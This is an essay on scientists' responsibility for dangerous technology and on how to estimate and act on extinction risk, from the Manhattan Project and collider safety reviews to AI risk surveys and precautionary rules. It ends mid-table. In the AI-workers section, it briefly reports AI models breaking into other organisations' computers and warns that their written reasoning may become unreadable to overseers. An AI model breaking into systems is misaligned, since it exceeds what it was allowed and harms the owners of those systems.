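Fifty years after Hiroshima, Hans Bethe, one of the most senior surviving members of the Manhattan Project, called on all scientists to "cease and desist" from creating, improving or making nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. By then the nuclear powers had thousands of warheads, which would have remained even if every scientist had obeyed. Bethe's own record shows how hard his advice is to follow. He at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer and other advisers opposed in 1949. He later joined, partly because he thought somebody else would do the work if he did not.

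### Joy's oath

Joy wanted scientists and engineers to act on Bethe's call by taking a version of the Hippocratic oath and having the courage to blow the whistle "even at high personal cost". The oath had a practical purpose, because inspectors who check that nobody is pursuing a forbidden technology cannot look everywhere and depend on insiders to tell them.

Doctors can lose their licence for breaking the profession's rules, but AI researchers need no licence, and Joy named no body that would enforce his code or protect researchers who followed it. An oath also works best when people agree on what breaks it, and AI researchers disagree about which work is too dangerous.

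People who raise concerns about the technology they build may risk their jobs. In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, the company accused them of passing on sensitive information, some of it to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. They told the board that they had acted within their duties, and OpenAI denies firing people for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers also warned the board that people may no longer be able to follow the reasoning that AI models write out before they act, and an OpenAI research manager said he fully agreed with their recommendations on this. Even so, colleagues who saw the three lose their jobs may decide to keep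 quiet.

### "Someone else will build it"

Bethe joined the hydrogen bomb project because he thought somebody else would do the work if he didn't, and people usually give the same reason for not quitting. If they are right, the effect of quitting depends on how the replacement differs from the person who leaves.

Suppose a researcher does 10 units of work a month. After she quits, her employer takes three months to find a successor, who does 9 units a month. Over the year the employer gets 81 units instead of 120. Of the 39 units lost, 30 come from the three-month vacancy and 9 from the successor's lower output. If an equally good successor started the next day, the employer would lose nothing.

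Quitting therefore makes more difference when few people have the skill, and when workers leave together. Suppose 50 qualified people are waiting for jobs at a company with 1,000 researchers. Any one researcher can say that someone else would do the work if they quit, but that excuse fails once more than 50 leave. People who quit can also influence others by explaining why. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, the project could manage without him, and he had to keep his reasons to himself, so he could not influence colleagues who had joined out of the same fear of Germany.

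Comparing the consequences of staying and leaving sometimes favours staying. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a keener man will take the job and push the work along faster. Anyone who counts only consequences should tell George to accept. Williams thought this leaves out George's integrity, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Even if only consequences count, George would have to be sure that he would keep working more slowly than his rival for years, while his salary depended on results.

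The "someone else" who would otherwise build the technology may also not exist. American and British scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb before the Germans could. When the war ended, they were astonished to learn that the Germans had been nowhere near one, as the philosopher Bertrand Russell recalls in *Has man a future?*

### "It is for politics to decide"

Brown and Duguid replied to Joy that society shapes a technology while it develops. If so, a builder's forecast is a poor guide to what will happen, because laws, markets and protests will change the technology's course. Joy himself noted in his essay, for example, that the public was uneasy about genetically modified food and seemed unwilling to accept it without labels.

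However, society can respond only to what it knows about. People could argue about modified food because it was in the shops. In June 1945 a handful of officials were deciding about the bomb, which voters had never heard of. The Chicago scientists sensibly described the danger, offered suggestions and left the decision to the government. The objection does count against engineers who want to settle the matter themselves, including those who run companies.

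### "Better that careful people build it"

Some leaders of AI companies think they meet their responsibility by building the technology. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that presents itself as the more safety-minded of the two, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic applies the replaceability argument to a whole company, reasoning that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it is better for the most careful developer to get there first.

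The argument holds only if a rival would build the technology anyway, the company stays careful under pressure, and there is some assurance that it does not speed up everyone else. The last condition is easy to forget. The Chicago scientists expected other countries to start racing no later than the morning after the first American demonstration of nuclear weapons. If several companies each believe they are the careful one, they will all race, and most of them must be wrong.

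Jacob Coxon, who did research at both companies, rejects the argument. He called joining the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. The podcaster Rob Wiblin objects to how Anthropic uses its influence. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he says the company privately circulated a draft law that would let the federal government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court that a catastrophe was imminent and that nothing milder would work. Each order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has reason to distrust a hostile administration, but in that case he would leave the power to stop a company with the states. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part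 that overrides state law, though by Wiblin's account it has not offered to let states halt training. A company that asks for trust because it is careful should want someone else to be able to stop it, and on this evidence Anthropic only partly wants that.

### What AI workers have done

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in late July, AI employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September. Senior figures signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

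The statement asked for the means to slow AI research but did not ask anyone to slow down, which helped it attract people who disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the wording for this broad appeal. The drawback is that the statement does not say when anyone should slow down, or by how much.

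Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the employees' statement and that Altman said developers might have to pace their work, while Meta declined to comment. By October, Altman and Amodei were calling for a slowdown, but the Trump administration, whose help the signatories had requested, opposed one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, partly credits the statement for pauses in training at both companies. The companies also had a more pressing reason to pause, because their models had just broken into other organisations' computers. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

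Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He left after four months, before any of his shares vested, which is some evidence that he meant it. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. So his charge that neither company acts responsibly is about the race itself and the compromises he expects people to make later.

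His posts reached more than 100 million people, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. Outsiders could not have learned this without them, and these disclosures may be the most useful result of the resignation. The resignation did not visibly slow Anthropic, which by November had released a newer model and was selling shares to the public, as Mowshowitz noted.

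*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes other safety researchers quitting both companies in February. Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat* reports that David Robinson, who had coordinated OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October over what he called the company's broken culture and urged AI companies to learn from the nuclear and aviation industries. Nobody has shown that these departures changed either company's plans.

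Wiblin thinks pressure from staff has worked remarkably well for such a modest effort, partly because companies fear losing people they need. He is campaigning for more of it, so he is not neutral, but his explanation is plausible while skilled researchers remain hard to replace. Researchers will have less influence as AI systems take over more of the research, because companies will need fewer of them.

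## How can anyone estimate the chance of an extinction that has never happened?

Evan Hubinger estimates a chance above 10 percent that AI kills everyone within a decade. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from the number of houses that burn down each year, but humanity has never gone extinct, so his estimate cannot come from counting past cases. The alternatives include calculating how the disaster would unfold and studying a natural event that resembles it. Physicists have used both methods to check whether their experiments might destroy the world, but estimates for AI rest mostly on people's judgment.

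### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss atomic weapons, and Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so the heat of the explosion might start a reaction that spread through all the air. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Before the first atomic test, Trinity, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi relieved the tension by offering bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

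A fire spreads only if the burning part produces heat faster than it loses it. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin applied this test to air in a report for Los Alamos. They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, and still found that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. The losses were always at least about 1.6 times the gains, and they came that close only at a temperature no bomb then under consideration could reach. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The report is from 1946, a year after Trinity, but Bethe maintained that this had been clear before the test.

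The report was more guarded than Bethe later became. According to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the report allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It gave no figure for the chance of catastrophe. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Decades later he called it "simply impossible", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

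Joy nevertheless wrote that a revised calculation had reduced the danger to "a three-in-a-million chance". The number goes back to an article by the novelist Pearl Buck in The American Weekly in March 1959, based on an interview with Compton. According to Kent's summary, Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Joy therefore presented the most risk Compton would accept as the calculated risk. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

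Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Bethe about the figure in April 2000. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. No known calculation produced the figure. Nautilus questions how much of an interview Compton gave, since many of his quotes match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity.

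### What the survival of the Moon can prove

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared it might destroy the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek called one such disaster "not plausible", and his comment set off a surge of calls from journalists, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). The laboratory's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the dangers.

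*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, focused mostly on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain a type of quark absent from ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, and if the collider could make one, it might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the planet. The physicists had theoretical reasons to doubt every step. They also had evidence from the Moon, which has survived billions of years of being struck by heavy nuclei in cosmic rays. They estimated that iron nuclei had hit iron on the lunar surface about 10²⁸ times, while the collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.

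They used the same method for the fear that empty space might be in an unstable state, which a violent enough collision could tip into a different one, destroying everything as the change spread. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe from which the effects would have reached us by now. Dividing the number of collisions in the collider by 10⁴⁷ gives a risk of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

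The limit for strangelets was much weaker because a collision on the Moon differs from one in a collider. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so any strangelet produced would fly off fast and might break up, whereas a head-on collision in a collider could leave it almost still. The physicists' limits for ten years of operation ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how they treated such differences. A second team used the rate at which stars explode to set a limit of 1 in 50 million. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several ways such limits could fail, though none affected the theoretical case against strangelets. All of these figures are upper limits rather than estimates, so they are compatible with a true risk of zero.

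Kent mainly objected that the physicists called their limits reassuring without asking how low the risk needed to be. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers dropped the remark after he criticised it, and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent multiplied the limits by the 6 billion people then alive. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone comes to 60,000 expected deaths. Even a 1 in 50 million chance comes to 120, and nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill that many people.

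Kent looked for a better standard in British policy on radioactive waste. As he reads it, the policy does not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. The yearly risk of killing 6 billion people would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the expected number of deaths the same. If future people count too, and 10 billion of them could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, the loss would be about ten million times greater and the limit would fall to 10⁻²².

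Alvaro de Rújula, who led the corresponding panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. He was wrong, since this is the ordinary way to compare a small chance of many deaths with a large chance of few. Others proposed an "asteroid test", which would allow any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, around one in a billion a year. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He accepted that his limits leave out the benefits of the research, which might justify looser ones.

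The American judge Richard Posner objected that the reviewers had strong motives to see the experiments go ahead, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008). But independent reviewers would also have had trouble meeting Kent's standard. Nobody can show with a single argument that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is much larger than that.

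### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for the final figure. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they give the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, the probability people actually need is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

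Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The case where the report is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

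Scientists probably get things badly wrong at least one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Some errors are in the calculation, as when a Mars probe was lost in 1999 because two teams used different units. Others are in the model. Los Alamos had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but in 1954 its designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The underlying theory can also be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it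 from within.

The case for RHIC's safety had a flaw too. If such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to ask about the risk would be on a planet that had survived by luck, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. They repaired the argument by using the Earth's age, since in a universe full of such disasters most observers would live on planets that had formed early. Their limit on the risk, below one in a trillion a year, was lower than the old one, so the original conclusion held even though the argument for it was incomplete.

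The weak point in the correction is the risk if the argument fails. In the example, Ord and colleagues simply assume one in a thousand. With one in a million instead, the total would be about two in a billion, hardly worse than the report's own figure. They admit that people have very little idea what number to use, and they think that for this reason nobody should assume a tiny one without an argument. This seems fair for a collider that creates conditions nobody has studied before, but it would be silly for dropping a pencil because, as they explain, without a plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil is no more likely to end the world than not dropping it.

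The correction also applies to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the weighted average of the two estimates is still about one in ten million. A safety case is stronger with several independent arguments, so that if one fails, another can still hold. For black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that they would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, any dangerous kind would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Mangano also spoke publicly of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The three arguments are reassuring, but no set of human arguments is reliable enough to support a probability that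 low.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed matters mainly for estimates of AI risk near 0 or 100 percent, and barely changes an estimate of 10 percent. Someone who argues that the risk is one in a million has to consider that the argument may fail, and so does someone who argues that extinction is nearly certain. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 99 percent but has a one in five chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 10 percent. The overall estimate then falls to about 81 percent.

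### What AI researchers and forecasters have estimated

AI has no equivalent of the Moon, because nobody knows of another place where superintelligence has been tried. No theory lets anyone calculate what such a system would do either, so researchers have mostly asked people what they think. The best-known results, from 2022 and 2023, are already out of date because the respondents had not seen AI do a week's work.

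In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A different group of respondents estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 percent. If these were careful estimates, the second would not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Many respondents seem to have had a vague worry and no settled number. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and people who were worried may have been more likely to answer.

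The figures people quote also word the outcome differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. It also cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and Amodei, who has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. A catastrophe on that scale could leave most people alive. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so they had reason to choose alarming figures.

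In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts, some of them on AI, and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, usually from months to a year or two ahead. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Participants exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuasive ones, but the gap hardly narrowed. In a later project, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their differences for weeks. The worried group ended at about 20 percent and the sceptics at about 0.1 percent.

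Each side has a reason to distrust the other. Many of the experts came from circles that already worried about existential risk, and people who find a danger convincing are more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters are used to questions on which dramatic predictions usually fail, and that experience misleads them when something really is new. So far both groups have underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. In the same tournament they gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' expectation of slow progress, but AI could progress fast without causing extinction.

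### How Joy's forecasts turned out

Joy was a computer designer, and his forecasts were most accurate close to his own field. He expected molecular assemblers by about 2020 and an "enormously lucrative" molecular electronics industry before 2010, but neither appeared.

His forecast of a millionfold gain in computing power by 2030 has done much better. The personal computers of 2000 could do something like a billion arithmetic operations a second. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can do about a million times as many, if one counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. It is too expensive for most households, at about $30,000 in 2025 by Scher and colleagues' figures. But the forecast came true early, although Joy had expected the gain to come from molecular electronics. Manufacturers instead kept improving silicon and put thousands of small processors on one chip. A forecast can be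 right even when the argument for it is bad, and likewise a flaw in a safety argument does not mean that disaster will follow.

Joy's prediction that an intelligent robot would be possible by 2030 is harder to judge, because AI software now does skilled work but robots still struggle in an ordinary kitchen.

Joy offered no number of his own for the risk of extinction. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put it at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". As Joy quotes them, neither estimate has a time limit, which makes them nearly useless. A 30 percent risk over ten years is about 3.5 percent a year, but over a thousand years it is less than 0.04 percent a year.

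### Are the figures too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point out that insurers can count past accidents and astronomers can calculate the paths of asteroids, but forecasters of AI extinction have no past cases to count and no comparable way to calculate the risk. These forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and putting a percentage on it makes it look more scientific than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a better justification than a guess they have no reason to share.

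A good forecasting record is little help, because rare events give forecasters almost no chance to be proved wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 possible disasters a 1 percent chance, and another gives each 0.1 percent. If none happens, the second looks better, but there was a 37 percent chance of that result even if the first was right. A hundred questions are too few to tell the two apart, and extinction is only one question. The history of "three in a million" also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because people repeated that number for decades although it was not based on any calculation.

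*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The paper argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that decision-makers have to use them when doing nothing is one of the options. A government that leaves AI alone because the estimates are poor is acting as if the risk were small enough to ignore, which is also an estimate with no better evidence behind it.

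The reply shows that nobody can avoid guessing, but not that anyone should trust a particular guess. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would make sense across a wide range of estimates. Even rough numbers can help to identify such measures. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of a catastrophe whose harm would be a thousand times the safeguard's cost. If one simply weighs each outcome by its probability, the safeguard is worth having whenever the risk is above 0.2 percent, so the median expert and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament should both want it. If the safeguard cost ten times as much, the risk would have to be above 2 percent, and they would disagree.

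## Which rule of caution fits a harm that cannot be undone?

People often judge a safeguard by weighing each outcome by its probability, but many distrust this method when a mistake would be permanent and have proposed other rules. To see how these rules differ, suppose a company has built an AI system that would have a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction if launched today. Five years of safety work would cut the chance to 1 percent, but in the meantime everyone would go without the system's benefits, such as new medicines. The company can launch now, launch in five years or never launch. Nobody has such precise estimates for a real system, but fixed numbers make the rules easier to compare.

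### Weighing outcomes by their probability

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With 8 billion people alive, launching now means 400 million expected deaths, and launching in five years means 80 million. If the system would save 10 million lives a year, waiting would mean 50 million people die whom it could have saved, but would avoid 320 million expected deaths, so the company should wait. It should still launch after five years, because the system would make up for the 80 million expected deaths within eight years.

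The company should launch immediately only if the system would save more than about 64 million lives a year, roughly the number of people who now die each year. This calculation counts every death equally and leaves out future generations, and changing either assumption could change the answer.

By expected value, a 5 percent chance of losing everyone is no worse than the certain loss of 400 million people. Many would disagree, because the certain loss would still leave 7.6 billion people who could carry on. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that people may reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. In her example, someone choosing a career has a 99 percent chance of success in law, worth 1 to them, and a 10 percent chance of success in music, worth 10. Music has a slightly higher expected value, 1 compared with 0.99.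 But a cautious person might weight success by the square of its probability, which makes law worth 0.98 and music 0.1.

The same weighting would make the company more patient. Humanity's chance of survival is 95 percent with a launch now and 99 percent with a launch in five years, and squaring these gives about 90 and 98 percent. This widens the gap from 4 points to nearly 8, so the company should wait even if the system would save 120 million lives a year, about twice the number of people who now die each year. Good outcomes still count in Buchak's approach, so a cautious company could eventually accept the remaining 1 percent risk of extinction. Humanity could not repeat a gamble that ended in extinction, and Buchak adds that attitudes to risk matter most in gambles people take only once, because luck evens out over many repetitions.

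### The precautionary principle

The best-known alternative to expected value is the precautionary principle, which has many versions. *Unifying the Precautionary Principle* (MacLeod, 2004) compared nine and found that all call for some action against a possible harm before anyone is certain of it. Most would restrict the dangerous activity. Two would make its supporters prove that it is safe, whereas normally its opponents must prove that it is harmful. Another would change how scientists judge evidence, so that they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a real danger.

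The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds this unobjectionable, since people wear seat belts without knowing that they will crash. But it gives the company little guidance. The company could not put off precautions on the grounds that nobody has proved the 5 percent figure, but it still would not know how long to wait.

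The 1982 United Nations World Charter for Nature has a much stronger version, under which an activity should not go ahead until people fully understand its potential harm. In 1998 a meeting of environmentalists issued the Wingspread Declaration, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under these rules the company could not launch now. It could not launch in five years either, because nobody would accept a 1 percent chance of extinction as proof of safety.

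Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. It would forbid a company even to hold back an AI system that would cure diseases, because people may die without it and nobody can prove that they won't. The principle therefore "leads in no direction at all", as he wrote in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003).

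Sunstein gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. A stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from six to more than a hundred lives a year. But regulation also makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. On the most pessimistic estimate he cites, every $7 million of cost leads to one death, so the limit could have killed almost 30 people a year. Sunstein does not vouch for that estimate, but someone who wants to avoid every possible harm cannot ignore it. He thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They notice the dangers of a new technology more readily than the benefits they would miss without it, and they often imagine that nature is safe.

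Sunstein's objection defeats a rule against all risk. It is weaker against a rule that ranks risks by how bad they are, because extinction would deprive people of the new medicines along with everything else. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein himself supports special precautions against the worst cases.

### When should the worst case decide?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes a narrower principle based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Suppose option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone following maximin would choose B, because a slap is better than a bullet. But if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million, many people might still prefer A, so the rule needs limits.

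Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, would apply maximin only under three conditions he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and face an outcome they could not accept.

Extinction is plainly an unacceptable outcome. It is less clear whether AI meets the condition about probabilities. The condition fails in the example, where the company knows the odds. In reality, groups of forecasters have given figures from about 0.1 to about 20 percent, so nobody has a reliable one. But people can often decide from a range. Suppose the risk of launching now is between 1 and 20 percent, and five years of work would remove four fifths of it. If 50 million people would die because of the wait, waiting would still be expected to save more lives than it lost across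 the whole range, and the company does not need maximin. At a risk of 0.1 percent, however, waiting would be expected to lose more lives than it saved. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes one response to such doubt: deciding as if the unfavourable probabilities were correct.

The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein objects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. Gardiner's discussion of climate change suggests a partial answer. He cites an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 percent of world production, and the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that at that price Americans' incomes would double by 2062 instead of 2060. Similarly, a five-year delay would postpone most of AI's benefits without cancelling them. People who live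 to enjoy those benefits might not mind the wait much, but it would matter a great deal to someone dying of a disease that the system could cure.

Gardiner's principle also fits the example awkwardly. The worst outcome is the same whether the company launches now or in five years, so maximin gives it no reason to prefer a 1 percent risk to a 5 percent one. The rule supports only a permanent refusal to launch. But the principle requires that people care little about the benefits they give up, and they are least likely to do so when they would lose those benefits forever.

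Sunstein also complains that Gardiner's conditions make the principle trivial, because people will avoid a catastrophe anyway if doing so means giving up almost nothing. This is too quick, because Gardiner means that people care little about the gains they would give up compared with the catastrophe, and those gains can still be large. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) raises a deeper doubt, denying that Gardiner's principle captures what people mean by caution and arguing that a handful of different practices from navigation do so better. This seems right to the extent that a ship's crew relies on charts, lookouts and lifeboats without having to decide which is the real principle of caution.

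### A catastrophe on the other side

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson criticized a version of the precautionary principle that justifies precautions against any possible catastrophe, however improbable. People can always imagine the precautions leading to catastrophe too. The company's delay, for instance, might leave humanity without the one system that could have stopped a deadly pandemic. If possibility alone is enough, this scenario counts against the delay as much as an AI catastrophe counts for it, and the principle can't help the company decide.

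Gardiner replies that only realistic threats should count. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster thinks all scholars of the principle agree that a far-fetched fantasy does not call for precaution. This requirement rules out Manson's wilder possibilities, but it does not settle the case of AI, because both stories are realistic. Many of the people who worry about AI also worry about engineered pandemics.

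Comparing the two risks answers Manson in the example. Suppose everything other than the system carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year, and the system would eliminate all of that risk. Waiting five years then adds about half a percentage point of risk and removes four percentage points. The delay is clearly safer, but showing this requires estimates of both risks, and the precautionary principle was supposed to work without them.

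### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve the principle for ruin, meaning a loss nobody can recover from. A gambler who loses his fortune cannot win it back, because he has nothing left to bet. They would leave local and recoverable harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and forbid any action that could ruin humanity or the living world.

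Part of the argument for strict caution is that small risks accumulate when they are repeated. A 1 percent risk of ruin each year becomes a risk of about 63 percent over a century, because the chance of surviving all hundred years is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. A company that keeps accepting such a risk because it is small will eventually be ruined. With AI, each new system could be another gamble of this kind. If each launch carries a 5 percent risk of extinction, ten launches carry a total risk of about 40 percent. At 1 percent each, the total is just under 10 percent.

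But ruin becomes certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. If the first launch carries a 1 percent risk and each later launch carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2 percent however many launches follow. The argument is therefore strongest against a developer who keeps taking the same risk.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinite harm is still infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. But 5 percent of infinity is no larger than 1 percent of infinity, so the company would have no reason to spend five years on safety. Never launching also carries some chance of extinction from other causes, so its expected harm would be infinite too. Taleb and colleagues reply that life has survived natural dangers for 3 billion years, which makes the risk from them practically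 zero. That record doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered diseases. A more useful version of their rule would drop the infinite harm and require people to make the total probability of ruin as small as they can.

The rule is hard to apply, as Taleb and colleagues' own use of it shows. They concluded that genetically modified crops threaten global ruin and need severe limits, while nuclear energy does not. A decade later Sunstein remarked that modified crops, which Gardiner had also cited, look badly out of date as an example. Taleb and colleagues could answer that a decade without disaster proves nothing, since evidence of ruin always comes too late, but then no experience could count against any prediction of ruin. Whoever invokes the rule therefore has to show how the harm could spread across the world. For AI there is at least a plausible route, because software can copy itself over networks.

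### What waiting can buy

Even people who accept expected value have a reason to wait that a simple expected-value calculation leaves out. They cannot undo a launch, but if they wait, they can still launch later or cancel. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value."

Suppose the 5 percent risk comes from not knowing what kind of system the company has built. Out of every 100 such systems, 95 are safe and 5 are fatal, and five years of testing would expose 4 of the 5 fatal ones. A safe system is worth 100 units if the company launches it now and 90 if it launches in five years. Extinction is worth -1,000 units, and cancelling is worth 0.

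| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 45 |
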